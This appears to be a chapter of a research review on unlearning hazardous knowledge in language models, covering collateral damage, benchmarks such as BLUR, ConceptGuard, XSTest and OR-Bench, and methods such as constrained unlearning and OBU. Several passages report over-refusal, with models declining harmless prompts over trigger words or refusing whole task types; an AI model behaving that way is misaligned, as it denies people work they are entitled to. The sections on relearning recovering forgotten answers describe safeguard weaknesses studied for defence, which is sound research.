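In the main experiments, Ko and colleagues updated a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory. When they ran LLMU on all the parameters with a much lower learning rate, about 24% of adjacent answers got the lowest rating and the MT-Bench score stayed at 6.62. The three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of two points on the ten-point scale. The exact loss from LLMU therefore depends on settings and chance, although they found some loss in every version of the experiment. They tested only one released RMU model, so it's unclear how much RMU's loss varies in the same way.

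Further training of the LLMU model on the questions it had failed eliminated the adjacent failures, but harmful answers returned in 10% of cases with ordinary training and 90% with a KL term. A new search then found new failures in both repaired models.

Ko and colleagues next added 600 latent and 100 adjacent questions to the retain set, then unlearned and searched again. Over three rounds of this, the adjacent failure rate went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, while the latent rate stayed between 87% and 95%. They call the trade-off persistent. That is fair for LLMU, but they tried the repair only on that method and always continued unlearning until no harmful answers remained, which was the damaging part of the earlier run.

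### Questions that touch both sets

A question can involve both knowledge a model should forget and knowledge it should keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon, so it's unclear whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons knowledge should answer. They built their benchmark, BLUR, because they argue that other benchmarks use forget and retain questions with little in common, which makes unlearning look more precise than it is.

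BLUR's main test is much simpler than the Botox example. It joins a forget question and an unrelated retain question into one prompt. For WMDP, one prompt combines a question about cloning part of a norovirus with one about Euler's theorem in number theory. After successful unlearning, a model would still answer the mathematics question.

Hu and colleagues measured this by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the original model's answer to the retain question that reappears, in order, in the unlearned model's answer. The table below shows the scores for Zephyr-7B after unlearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts. The last column gives the perplexity, computed by the original model, of the answers to the retain questions asked alone. Perplexity is higher for less probable text, and the original model's own answers scored 1.4.

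| Method | Retain question alone | Joined to a forget question | Perplexity, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 | 108 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.29 | 0.08 | 69 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 | 101 |
| NPO + KL | 0.20 | 0.03 | 447 |
| SCRUB | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.4 |

Joining the questions cut the overlap to about a third or less in every case. In the same test on Harry Potter trivia, joining them cut it roughly in half.

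Unlearning may not have caused all of this drop. Any model that has to answer two questions may answer each less fully, and the main results include no joined score for the original model. Fluent answers about ordinary college subjects also shouldn't have perplexities of 69 or more, so four of the five models were probably working poorly before they were given a joined question. Gentler settings might have avoided this. SCRUB is the exception, and its score still fell by more than two thirds. That is the best evidence in this test of damage that bad tuning can't easily explain, though it too lacks a comparison with the original model.

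A second test replaces wrong answers in MMLU questions with terms that are common in the forget set. In one algebra question, a wrong answer becomes "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. The right answer is still there, so accuracy should not change. It moved by less than two points under gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, but fell from 61.0% to 49.7% under RMU.

RMU had not erased the algebra, since the model did better on the same questions without the added terms. The terms seem to disrupt the model's handling of any text they appear in. This looks more like a consequence of how RMU works than of a badly chosen setting, though testing several strengths of RMU would settle the question. The disruption would be a serious nuisance in practice, because a hospital's documents are full of such terms even when the question is about scheduling.

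In BLUR's relearning test, Hu and colleagues trained the unlearned models a little further on harmless text and checked whether the hazardous answers came back. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the overlap with the original hazardous answers was 0.12. Training on general college biology raised it to 0.17, and training on Lorem Ipsum, the meaningless Latin that printers use as filler, raised it to 0.15. Most of the recovery after biology training therefore probably came from the model writing more normally again, rather than from restored knowledge of biology. Training on text loosely related to the forgotten material had a much larger effect, raising the overlap to 0.31.

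### Neighbours of a famous person

*RWKU* (2024) measures how much related knowledge a model loses when it unlearns a target, using the same questions for every method. The targets are 200 famous people whom language models know from pretraining. It has 13,131 questions to test whether a model has forgotten these people, and 11,379 neighbour questions about closely related things that the model should still know. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) explains that the neighbour questions are either direct questions or sentences with a blank to fill, and that the score is the overlap with the correct answer. *RWKU* reports that methods have difficulty balancing thorough forgetting with keeping the neighbouring knowledge intact.

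RWKU allows fair comparisons between methods because it tests them all on the same questions. Ko and colleagues' latent questions don't, because they are written separately for each method to make it fail. However, their search can find failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the butterfly, while RWKU finds only losses of knowledge near a target.

Hu and colleagues decided against using RWKU's neighbour questions in BLUR because they thought some neighbours were so closely related to the target that a properly unlearned model might lose them too. Instead, they had GPT-4o write questions on subjects unrelated to any of the 200 people. The disagreement is about where the forget set ends. If a model has to forget a singer, it isn't obvious whether it should still be able to name the drummer on her first album. Jeung and colleagues could answer this kind of question in DUSK because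 they invented its professors and could train a model on only the retain data. Doing the same for a real celebrity would mean retraining Llama 3 without that person's data, which is impractical.

Questions can also be near the forget questions in sentence structure. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee's case study on unlearning people and other entities, adds a set of questions chosen for this similarity. A question about an unrelated person can have a similar structure and still be absent from RWKU's neighbours.

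RWKU observed this difficulty with particular methods at particular settings. A method could get a poor neighbour score because it can't separate a singer from her band or because it ran for too many steps, and the score doesn't show which.

### How far the damage reaches

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured the damage at three distances from the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After a model unlearned each set, they tested it on the forgotten passages, other passages from the same subject, and passages from the other nine subjects. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

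The measure is perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before, so 1 means no change. For Llama under gradient ascent, the average ratio was 5.20 on the forgotten passages, 3.80 on other text about the same subject, and 2.42 on text about other subjects. The ratios followed the same order for both models and all three methods.

To express how much damage leaks, Su and colleagues divide the logarithm of one ratio by the logarithm of another:

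$$\rho = \frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{after}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{before})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{after}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{before})}.$$

Here $f$ is the forget set and $e$ is the evaluation set. A value of 0 means the unlearning was perfectly selective, and 1 means it damaged the evaluation set as much as it damaged the forget set. The averages above give about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects. On this scale, gradient ascent on 50 Wikipedia passages therefore did more than half as much damage to passages on other subjects as to the forget set.

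Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages, for this one combination of model and method. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.3 points on the forgotten passages (from 61.4% to 52.1%), 3.6 on passages about the same subject and 2.9 on the others. The order is the same as for perplexity, but the gap between the last two groups almost disappears. The drop on the forgotten passages is also rather weak forgetting, given the loss of other knowledge.

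These losses are weak evidence of how much useful knowledge careful unlearning would destroy, because gradient ascent had no retain term and Su and colleagues kept the settings fixed throughout. NPO and UNDIAL did less damage but also produced less forgetting, with ratios of only 1.05 to 1.65 even on the passages targeted for forgetting. The decline with distance is harder to attribute to tuning, because it appeared under all three methods.

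They report that the damage also varied with the choice of forget set, by a factor of 2.15. That figure may be a slip, because it is also the ratio between 5.20 and 2.42, which they describe as the spread between distances. Their heatmaps do show some subjects causing wider damage than others. The damage was also fairly predictable. For Llama under gradient ascent, simple models that compared the forget and evaluation texts explained 75% to 82% of the variation in $\rho$ for subjects they hadn't been trained on, and 57% to 71% for a final held-out subject. The most useful predictors were relationships between the two sets, such as similarity of meaning, rather than properties of either set alone.

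### Losses over repeated requests

All these experiments measure one round of unlearning. A company that receives deletion requests or keeps learning about new hazards would have to repeat the process many times, and small losses could add up.

Suppose that each request removes a share $\delta$ of the useful knowledge that remains. After $n$ requests, the model retains

$$(1-\delta)^n.$$

RMU removed about 3% of Zephyr's MMLU score above guessing. If every request had the same effect, the model would retain 89% of that score after four requests and 54% after 20. These figures are extrapolations, and the actual loss per request could be smaller or larger. A second request about viruses would do less further damage, because the model would already have lost most of the virology it affected. But Chen and colleagues found that unlearning became harder as it went on, which would make later requests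 remove more useful knowledge.

Peleg and colleagues made three models unlearn four topics in sequence and measured what the models retained at different semantic distances from those topics. They also checked whether a forgotten topic returned while the model was unlearning the next one, and found that it didn't with their own method, JensUn++. Their summary for the three models averages performance over topics after the last one, which shows the total loss but not how much each request added. A steady loss per request would need a different explanation from a loss caused mostly by one topic.

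A developer can also avoid part of the problem by keeping a copy of the original model. When a new request arrives, the developer adds it to the earlier ones and unlearns the combined forget set from the original. Errors from earlier rounds then can't build up, but each round has to remove more material and repeat the whole procedure.

### Knowledge that defenders need

The fall in computer security knowledge is particularly worrying. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning cybersecurity could harm defenders as much as attackers, because most knowledge in the field is useful to both.

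Their forget set makes the warning plausible. They built it by searching GitHub for terms including "fuzzing", "dynamic analysis" and "network sniffing". Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of odd input to see whether it crashes, and programmers do it to their own code. A language model then kept only passages with very detailed offensive content, but the instructions for fuzzing somebody else's program are much the same as for fuzzing one's own. They also collected a computing retain set, which they didn't use in the end, with search terms that included "databases" and "web development" but none about defence.

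After unlearning, MMLU scores for computer security fell by 20 points on Zephyr, 22 on Mixtral and 38 on Yi-34B. The claim that defenders would do their jobs worse as a result is still untested. Exam questions don't test whether a model can find a flaw in a program, and none of these studies compared how many flaws the original and unlearned models found in the same code. As with virology, the drop could be this large partly because the retain set contained hardly any security material.

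Li and colleagues are more optimistic about biology. They suggest that developers could remove some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, with little effect on work on countermeasures. This may be true of the history, but RMU's target was broader. The knowledge holes that Ko and colleagues found in the RMU model included questions about vaccine development and viral diagnostics, which are clearly defensive.

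A model may also need dangerous knowledge to warn people about danger. If it no longer knows which substances react to give off a toxic gas, it can't tell somebody to keep them apart. The evidence for this is anecdotal so far. Ko and colleagues include two such failures among their examples. The model that had unlearned with gradient ascent and a KL term just repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The LLMU model, asked how to dispose of dangerous chemicals, began describing the history of the word "India". Unlearning had continued until neither model gave any harmful answers, so gentler unlearning might have left these answers intact.

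## Whether a model can lose the harmful use and keep the benign one

A model that can no longer explain how to dispose of dangerous chemicals has lost a benign use of its chemistry knowledge along with the harmful ones. Many benchmarks would miss this because their retain sets are far in meaning from the unlearned content, a problem also raised in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Sahil Kale and Ian Harris designed *ConceptGuard* to test harmful and benign uses of the same concept together.

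### Harmful and benign answers in pairs

Kale and Harris started from a public collection of prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, each with a harmful response from GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled each prompt with the general concept behind it, such as encryption or chemical synthesis. Two graduate students then merged narrow labels into broader ones and discarded cases they couldn't agree on. This left 2,583 of the 6,732 labelled responses, covering 68 concepts. Cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation account for about a quarter of the remaining responses.

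For each harmful response, GPT-5 wrote a benign question about the same concept and an answer of similar length and structure. For example, one pair matches a request for a script that steals user data with a question about how to protect such data on a network. The harmful responses form the forget set, and the benign ones form the retain set. GPT-5 also wrote a test question for every response, worded so that a model would likely give that response.

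The original models rarely gave harmful answers to these questions, so there was little to unlearn. Kale and Harris therefore fine-tuned each model on both sets before applying four unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. They used Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters). Every method used the paired benign answers as its retain set, which is much closer to the target than the Wikipedia text that Li and colleagues used for RMU.

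### The contextual separation score

GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 0 to 1. For harmful questions, it gave higher ratings to answers that offered concrete steps or went along with the harmful aim, and lower ones to refusals and warnings. For benign questions, it rated how relevant, complete and clear the answer was. Contextual separation is the difference between the two averages, calculated for each concept $c$ and then combined:

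$$\mathrm{Sep}(f,c) = \mathrm{Help}_c(f) - \mathrm{Harm}_c(f), \qquad \mathrm{CtxtSep}(f) = \sum_{c} w_c\,\mathrm{Sep}(f,c).$$

Here $f$ is the model and $w_c$ is the concept's share of the questions. Since each concept has as many harmful questions as benign ones, the total is average helpfulness minus average harmfulness. A perfect model would score 1.

Each cell below gives helpfulness minus harmfulness. On Llama, RMU scores 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31, a model trained to refuse the harmful prompts scores 0.48 − 0.05 = 0.43, and a retain-only model scores 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62.

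| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 − 0.08 = 0.18 | 0.33 − 0.11 = 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 0.59 − 0.65 = −0.06 | 0.52 − 0.65 = −0.13 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.14 | 0.08 − 0.07 = 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.51 − 0.27 = 0.24 | 0.48 − 0.23 = 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31 | 0.48 − 0.22 = 0.26 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24 | 0.21 − 0.19 = 0.02 |
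| Refusal-trained | 0.48 − 0.05 = 0.43 | 0.42 − 0.08 = 0.34 |
| Retain-only | 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62 | 0.64 − 0.08 = 0.56 |

The difference is hard to interpret without its two parts. Qwen-2.5-3B scores 0.01 after gradient ascent because it is neither harmful nor useful, but a model that fully answered every question, harmful or benign, would score about the same. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen is closer to that second case after fine-tuning, with 0.66 for usefulness and 0.58 for harm, a difference of 0.08. Gradient ascent then lowers the two ratings to 0.08 and 0.11, a difference of −0.03. Judged by the difference alone, unlearning made this model worse, although it cut the harm rating by four fifths.

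Subtraction also weights harm and helpfulness equally, although the right weights depend on who is asking. In the earlier illustration, the benefit is 1, the harm is 500 and the misuse rate is 1%. If the ratings are treated as shares of the full benefit or harm, a model's value is 0.99 × Help − 5 × Harm. On Llama, this gives −0.54 for RMU and −0.18 for gradient ascent, reversing their order under subtraction. With a misuse rate of 0.1%, RMU is ahead again, by 0.41 to 0.18.

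### Two models that never learned the harmful answers

Kale and Harris trained both comparison models from the original Llama and the original Qwen-2.5-3B. The retain-only model learned only the benign answers. The refusal-trained model learned the same answers, plus a short refusal to every harmful prompt.

Kale and Harris conclude that the gap between unlearning and the retain-only model can be closed. The retain-only model shows that a model can be useful on these concepts without giving many harmful answers. It doesn't show that an unlearning method can produce such a model, because neither comparison model ever saw the harmful responses, while the unlearning methods had to undo ten passes of training on them. Kale and Harris themselves say that the refusal-trained model isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it had extra examples of how to refuse.

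This retain-only model also falls short of the formal standard, which requires training from scratch. It started as an ordinary chat model whose training data probably included a good deal about fraud and hacking, and whose developers had already trained it for safety. That safety training probably explains much of its low harm rating, since the original Llama's rating was already 0.08.

The earlier training may also explain why the added refusals did not measurably improve safety. The refusal-trained and retain-only models have the same harm ratings, 0.05 on Llama and 0.08 on Qwen, so the gap between their separation scores comes entirely from the refusal-trained model's lower helpfulness. Kale and Harris think some of that is over-refusal, declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

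The refusal-trained model did better than RMU, but that isn't evidence that refusal training removes knowledge. Yoon and colleagues don't count making a model refuse as unlearning.

The two comparison models also show that tests based on text overlap can miss harmful behavior that remains after unlearning. Kale and Harris gave each model the first 64 tokens of a harmful response and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. On Llama, the overlap fell from 0.69 before unlearning to 0.09 after SimNPO, almost the same as the retain-only model's 0.08. Yet the SimNPO model's harm rating was 0.27, more than five times the retain-only model's, because it still often helped with the same harmful requests even though it no longer reproduced the original responses.

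### Larger models and different concepts

RMU's separation rises with the size of the Qwen model, from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53. Part of this increase is also present in the original models, whose separation rises from 0.22 to 0.38 over the same range. But the gap between RMU and the original also grows, from 0.04 to 0.15. SimNPO reaches 0.41 at 7 billion parameters and stays there at 32 billion, while gradient ascent stays near zero at every size.

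RMU's results fit the idea that part of the overlap comes from limited capacity, but three models from one family are weak evidence. Even with 32 billion parameters, RMU falls just short of the 0.56 that the retain-only model reaches with 3 billion.

The concepts that separate well are mostly the same across methods. On Qwen-2.5-3B, anonymity and social media are among the best three concepts for all four methods, and robotics and surveillance are among the worst three. On Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications are the best three for every method. Automation is among the worst three for every method on Llama, but among the best three for three of the four methods on Qwen.

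Kale and Harris conclude that how well harmful use can be separated from benign use depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. This is true of which concepts separate well, but not of the overall score, which rises on Qwen-2.5-3B from 0.01 with gradient ascent to 0.26 with RMU. A developer therefore probably can't fix a concept that the model separates badly by changing the method, and results from one model are a poor guide to another.

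The original models may already differ in which requests they refuse, which could explain some of the pattern. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tested a newer method on the same benchmark with a simpler score that records only whether the model complies. An unmodified Qwen3.5-4B already scored 0.77.

The ranking of methods changed little in two further checks. SimNPO and RMU still led when every concept counted equally, so a few common concepts don't explain their advantage. Using a smaller share of the forget set raised separation slightly, probably because the benign answers then made up more of the training data.

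### How far to trust the scores

The benchmark leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so its results concern harms like fraud and disinformation. RMU may do better or worse at separating vaccine research from pathogen enhancement, which share much more technical detail than data theft and data protection do.

GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, so an unlearning method could learn to suppress GPT-3.5's style instead of harmful content. Having one model write both halves would help rule this out. Kale and Harris acknowledge the problem and add that the benign texts lean towards defence and education. This makes the texts in each pair easier to tell apart than real dual-use requests, where an honest user and a malicious one may want the same answer.

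The ratings also have problems. The original Llama got only 0.26 for helpfulness on harmless questions that it should handle easily, possibly because the researchers cut answers off at 375 tokens while the judge gave higher ratings to complete answers. Fine-tuning taught the models to write about 200 words, which fits within the limit. The judge also comes from the same family as the model that wrote the benign texts, so it may give higher ratings to answers in their style. Its instructions for rating helpfulness don't mention accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer could score well.

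People agreed with the judge only moderately at first. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.44. After Kale and Harris rewrote the judge's instructions, kappa rose to 0.72 on a new sample of 200 answers.

The ranking of the unlearning methods is less reliable than the gap between them and the retain-only model. Kale and Harris used the same untuned settings across methods and ran gradient ascent for ten passes, as many as the original fine-tuning. Ko and colleagues found that most of one method's damage came from running it too long, so a shorter run might have left the gradient-ascent models more useful.

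The paper is also inconsistent about how many runs it is based on. It describes each model's results as averages over three random seeds, but lists one run per setting among its limitations. If there was only one, the difference between RMU's 0.26 and SimNPO's 0.25 on Qwen-2.5-3B means nothing, and even 0.31 against 0.24 on Llama could be luck. The gap between 0.31 and 0.62 is much harder to explain by luck.

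### XSTest and OR-Bench

Researchers had already built contrasting prompts to study over-refusal in ordinary chat models. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and others cover violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person.

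The table gives the share of prompts that each model answered without any refusal. The last column is the share for safe prompts minus the share for unsafe prompts, which is similar to contextual separation. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question.

| Model | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 40.4% | 0% | 0.40 |
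| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 70.4% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 98.4% | 64.0% | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 81.2% | 3.5% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 0.5% | 0.91 |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt and Mistral without one have similar gaps between their refusal rates on safe and unsafe questions, but Llama 2 refuses too many safe questions and Mistral refuses too few unsafe ones. Removing Llama 2's system prompt raised the share of safe questions it answered by 30 percentage points, and it still didn't fully answer any unsafe question, so safety doesn't always require over-refusal.

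Röttger and colleagues attribute the mistakes to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to words such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Llama 2 with its original prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts, including one about how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty.

XSTest soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions properly. Cui, Chiang and colleagues automated the writing of prompts instead. One model wrote harmful prompts and turned each into five milder ones, and three other models voted on which of the milder ones were safe. This gave 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts.

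Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of a hard subset of safe prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Cui and colleagues take this to mean that most models gain safety by over-refusing. The correlation doesn't mean the trade-off is inevitable. The researchers also selected the hard subset for refusals, so refusal rates on it overstate what ordinary users see. Newer models have improved. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six of them in August 2026 and describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated.

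XSTest and OR-Bench can't replace ConceptGuard for studying unlearning, because both measure refusals. XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if the answer is wrong. On its full set of 80,000 prompts, OR-Bench detects refusals by matching phrases that models use when they refuse. An unlearned model that responds to a virology question with disconnected words hasn't refused, so it could pass either test. ConceptGuard's judge gives incomprehensible answers a very low helpfulness rating.

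### Requests with the same wording

All three tests decide whether a request is harmful from its text, and they can't check what the user does with the answer. Cui and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. By their definition, a model should answer, but a thief could ask the same question and learn the same methods. ConceptGuard counts a request for a script that steals user data as harmful, even if a company has hired the user to test its own network.

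A model could therefore get a perfect separation score and still help malicious users who phrase their requests innocently. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, has the same problem. The 15 prompts that a model should refuse must have no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic framing, but anyone who wants a harmful answer can add a sentence about developing a treatment.

In cybersecurity, some models seem to decide by the type of task instead of making this judgement. *CyberDualEval* counts 587 of its requests as safe at one setting of its risk threshold. Of these, 430 are for analysis and 157 are for lower-risk code that demonstrates a flaw. GPT-6 Astra refused every request for such code or for a working attack, and answered all but five of the requests for analysis. It therefore answered 72.4% of the safe requests, almost the same as the 73.3% that would result from accepting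 all analysis and refusing everything else. Four other models also refused all the riskier requests but answered fewer of the safe ones, with the lowest answering 37.6%.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic isn't enough for dual-use requests. It proposes judging each prompt on several dimensions that affect whether an answer would favour attackers or defenders. This might let a model answer some of those 157 requests, but it would still be judging them by their content.

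## Methods that try to lower the cost

Most methods tested so far add a retain loss, multiplied by a fixed weight $\lambda$, to the forget loss. The developer has to choose $\lambda$ before seeing how much damage the forgetting will do, and nothing in the sum limits that damage. Some newer methods try to control the damage more directly by limiting the retain loss, blocking certain parameter changes, or training on examples close to the boundary of the forget set.

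### A limit on the retain loss

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, turn retained performance into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\; L_f(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_r(\theta)\le\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon=(1+\alpha)\,L_r(\theta_{ref}).$$

Here $\theta_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\alpha$ is the proportional rise in retain loss that the developer will accept. If the original retain loss is 2.0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the limit is 2.2.

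The weight $\lambda$ returns as what optimisation theory calls a dual variable. Training minimises $L_f+\lambda(L_r-\varepsilon)$, and after an initial period with $\lambda$ fixed, each parameter update is followed by an update to the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(L_r(\theta)-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. A retain loss of 2.5 exceeds the limit by 0.3, so $\lambda$ rises and the next update does more to protect the retain set. A loss of 2.0 makes $\lambda$ fall. If $\lambda$ reaches zero, training ignores the retain set and concentrates on forgetting until the loss goes over the limit again. Entesari's team argue that an ordinary retain loss wastes effort by trying to improve performance that was already good enough.

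They also replace gradient ascent with a forget loss that cannot fall below zero. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, $z_k$. The loss is the squared gap between the highest score and the average score, so it is zero when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a gap of 5, no token can have a probability above about 0.15%.

Entesari and colleagues tested this on the version of TOFU that removes 10% of the invented authors. The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 3B. Forget success combines the truth ratio with how low a probability the model gives the forgotten answer and how little its output overlaps with that answer's text. A language model rated fluency out of 10.

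| Model | Model utility | Forget success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.660 | 0.083 | 9.8 |
| Retain-only model | 0.645 | 0.694 | 9.7 |
| Gradient difference | 0.529 | 0.583 | 8.2 |
| NPO | 0.514 | 0.676 | 9.3 |
| SimNPO | 0.653 | 0.196 | 9.8 |
| RMU | 0.644 | 0.561 | 9.5 |
| Constrained unlearning | 0.680 | 0.914 | 7.8 |

The constrained method has the highest utility and forget success, but it overshoots the retain-only model by a wide margin. The retain-only model still answers fluently, while the constrained method's forget loss pushes the model towards random tokens. When Peleg and colleagues later tested the method on real topics, 80% of one model's answers to forget questions were gibberish, as were 58% of another's.

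The comparison with other methods is also weak. All the baselines used $\lambda=1$, and the researchers didn't have the resources for extensive tuning. SimNPO caused very little forgetting here, although it came close to a retain-only model in Fan and colleagues' tests on a different model and a smaller forget set.

On the news articles in MUSE, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers about retained articles rose from 0.43 to 0.45 with Llama 2 13B. With Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.56 to 0.40, lower than with any of the four other methods tested.

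A constraint on retained performance does not fully rule out a drop like that. The theory behind the guarantee requires both losses to be convex, which they can be as functions of the model's output but not as functions of a neural network's parameters. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may therefore not strictly hold. The weight also rises only after the loss exceeds the limit, and the published algorithm returns the final model without checking it against the limit, though a developer could easily add that check.

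Even a model that met the limit exactly could have lost a whole subject, because the constraint applies to the average. Suppose that vaccine design makes up 1% of the retain set, and every example starts with a loss of 2.0. The loss on vaccine design could rise to 22 while everything else stayed the same, and the average would be

$$0.01\times 22+0.99\times 2=2.2,$$

which is within the limit. Giving vaccine design its own constraint would prevent this, but only for subjects that the developer had thought to list. The paper has no experiment on hazardous knowledge, and doesn't test whether jailbreaks or further training bring back what the model forgot.

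### Changes outside the benign directions

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU), which Ronchetti proposed in October 2026, protects the model's activations instead of its average loss. It takes a collection of hazardous text and a set of benign queries on closely related subjects, and uses the benign queries to determine which directions the update must leave unchanged.

Many steps inside a language model multiply an activation $h$ by a matrix of parameters $W$. OBU first runs the benign queries through the model, records the activations that reach $W$, and averages their products:

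$$K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} h_t h_t^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors of $K$ are perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length one, and each eigenvalue $\sigma_j$ is the average squared length of the benign activations along $v_j$. OBU puts the largest eigenvalues first and keeps just enough directions to account for a chosen share $\tau$ of the total, usually 95%. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, it defines

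$$P=I-VV^{\top}, \qquad W'=W+\Delta W\,P,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change that unlearning makes.

Any activation inside the protected subspace is a combination of the columns of $V$, so $h=Vc$ for some list of coefficients $c$. The columns are perpendicular and have length one, so $V^{\top}V=I$, and

$$Ph=Vc-V(V^{\top}V)c=Vc-Vc=0.$$

It follows that $W'h=Wh$. This holds for any $\Delta W$, however large, whereas the gradient projections discussed earlier were accurate only for small steps.

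### What leaks through

Real benign activations don't lie entirely inside the subspace. Each one has a part $h_\parallel$ inside it and a remainder $h_\perp$ outside, so

$$W'h=Wh+\Delta W\,h_\perp, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|h_\perp\|^2\le(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2.$$

At $\tau=0.95$, the remainder can hold 5% of the average squared length, so it can typically be 22% as long as the whole activation ($\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$). Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 reduces this to 10%. The bound also doesn't limit the size of $\Delta W$. Unlearning can only use the unprotected directions, so a large change there could still disturb benign answers.

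The bound also applies only to the queries used to build $K$. A benign question about a topic absent from those queries may have much more of its activation outside the subspace.

Protecting a subspace also limits forgetting, as it did with the gradient projections. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar projection and describes the extreme case, in which the activations for the forget set lie wholly inside the protected subspace and no update that the projection allows can change them.

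Ronchetti measured how much room is left for unlearning after protecting benign queries. With 100 benign queries, 95% of the benign total took up an average of only 8% of the dimensions in the last quarter of the layers, at the point where OBU intervenes. In a separate measurement elsewhere in the network, the protected share grew from 4% with 10 queries to 27% with 500, and protecting 99% of the total with 500 queries took up 59%. Ronchetti reports using 2,076 benign queries for the unlearning itself, so it probably left less room than the 8% figure suggests.

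### Two versions of OBU

Projected LoRA trains a small set of added parameters by a bounded form of gradient ascent on hazardous text, with $P$ applied to every activation before it reaches them. The other version edits the weights directly and needs no training. It finds the main directions of the hazardous activations in the same way as the benign ones, builds a projection $P_f$ onto them, and subtracts what the layer does with them outside the protected subspace:

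$$W'=W-W P_f P.$$

Ronchetti used 800 passages from WMDP's cybersecurity forget set as the hazardous text and took the benign queries from ConceptGuard's pairs, holding back 519 of those pairs for testing. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage before unlearning, after Projected LoRA and after the weight edit, all at $\tau=0.95$. Harmful compliance is the share of ConceptGuard's harmful requests that the model complied with. Where the paper gives only the difference between benign and harmful compliance, harmful compliance is calculated from that difference.

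| Model | Harmful compliance | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 / 22.2 | 49.3 → 48.0 / 48.2 | 73.9 → 72.9 / 73.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 / 40.8 | 41.1 → 40.6 / 39.1 | 57.1 → 56.3 / 54.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 / 73.2 | 38.4 → 28.1 / 31.5 | 52.4 → 32.3 / 41.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 / 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 / 41.6 | 58.0 → 58.2 / 57.3 |

Projected LoRA produced a large improvement only on Qwen. It had a much smaller effect on Gemma and none on SmolLM. The weight edit lowered Gemma's WMDP score by two points but raised its harmful compliance by ten. Perhaps the directions the edit removed had also helped Gemma detect requests it should refuse.

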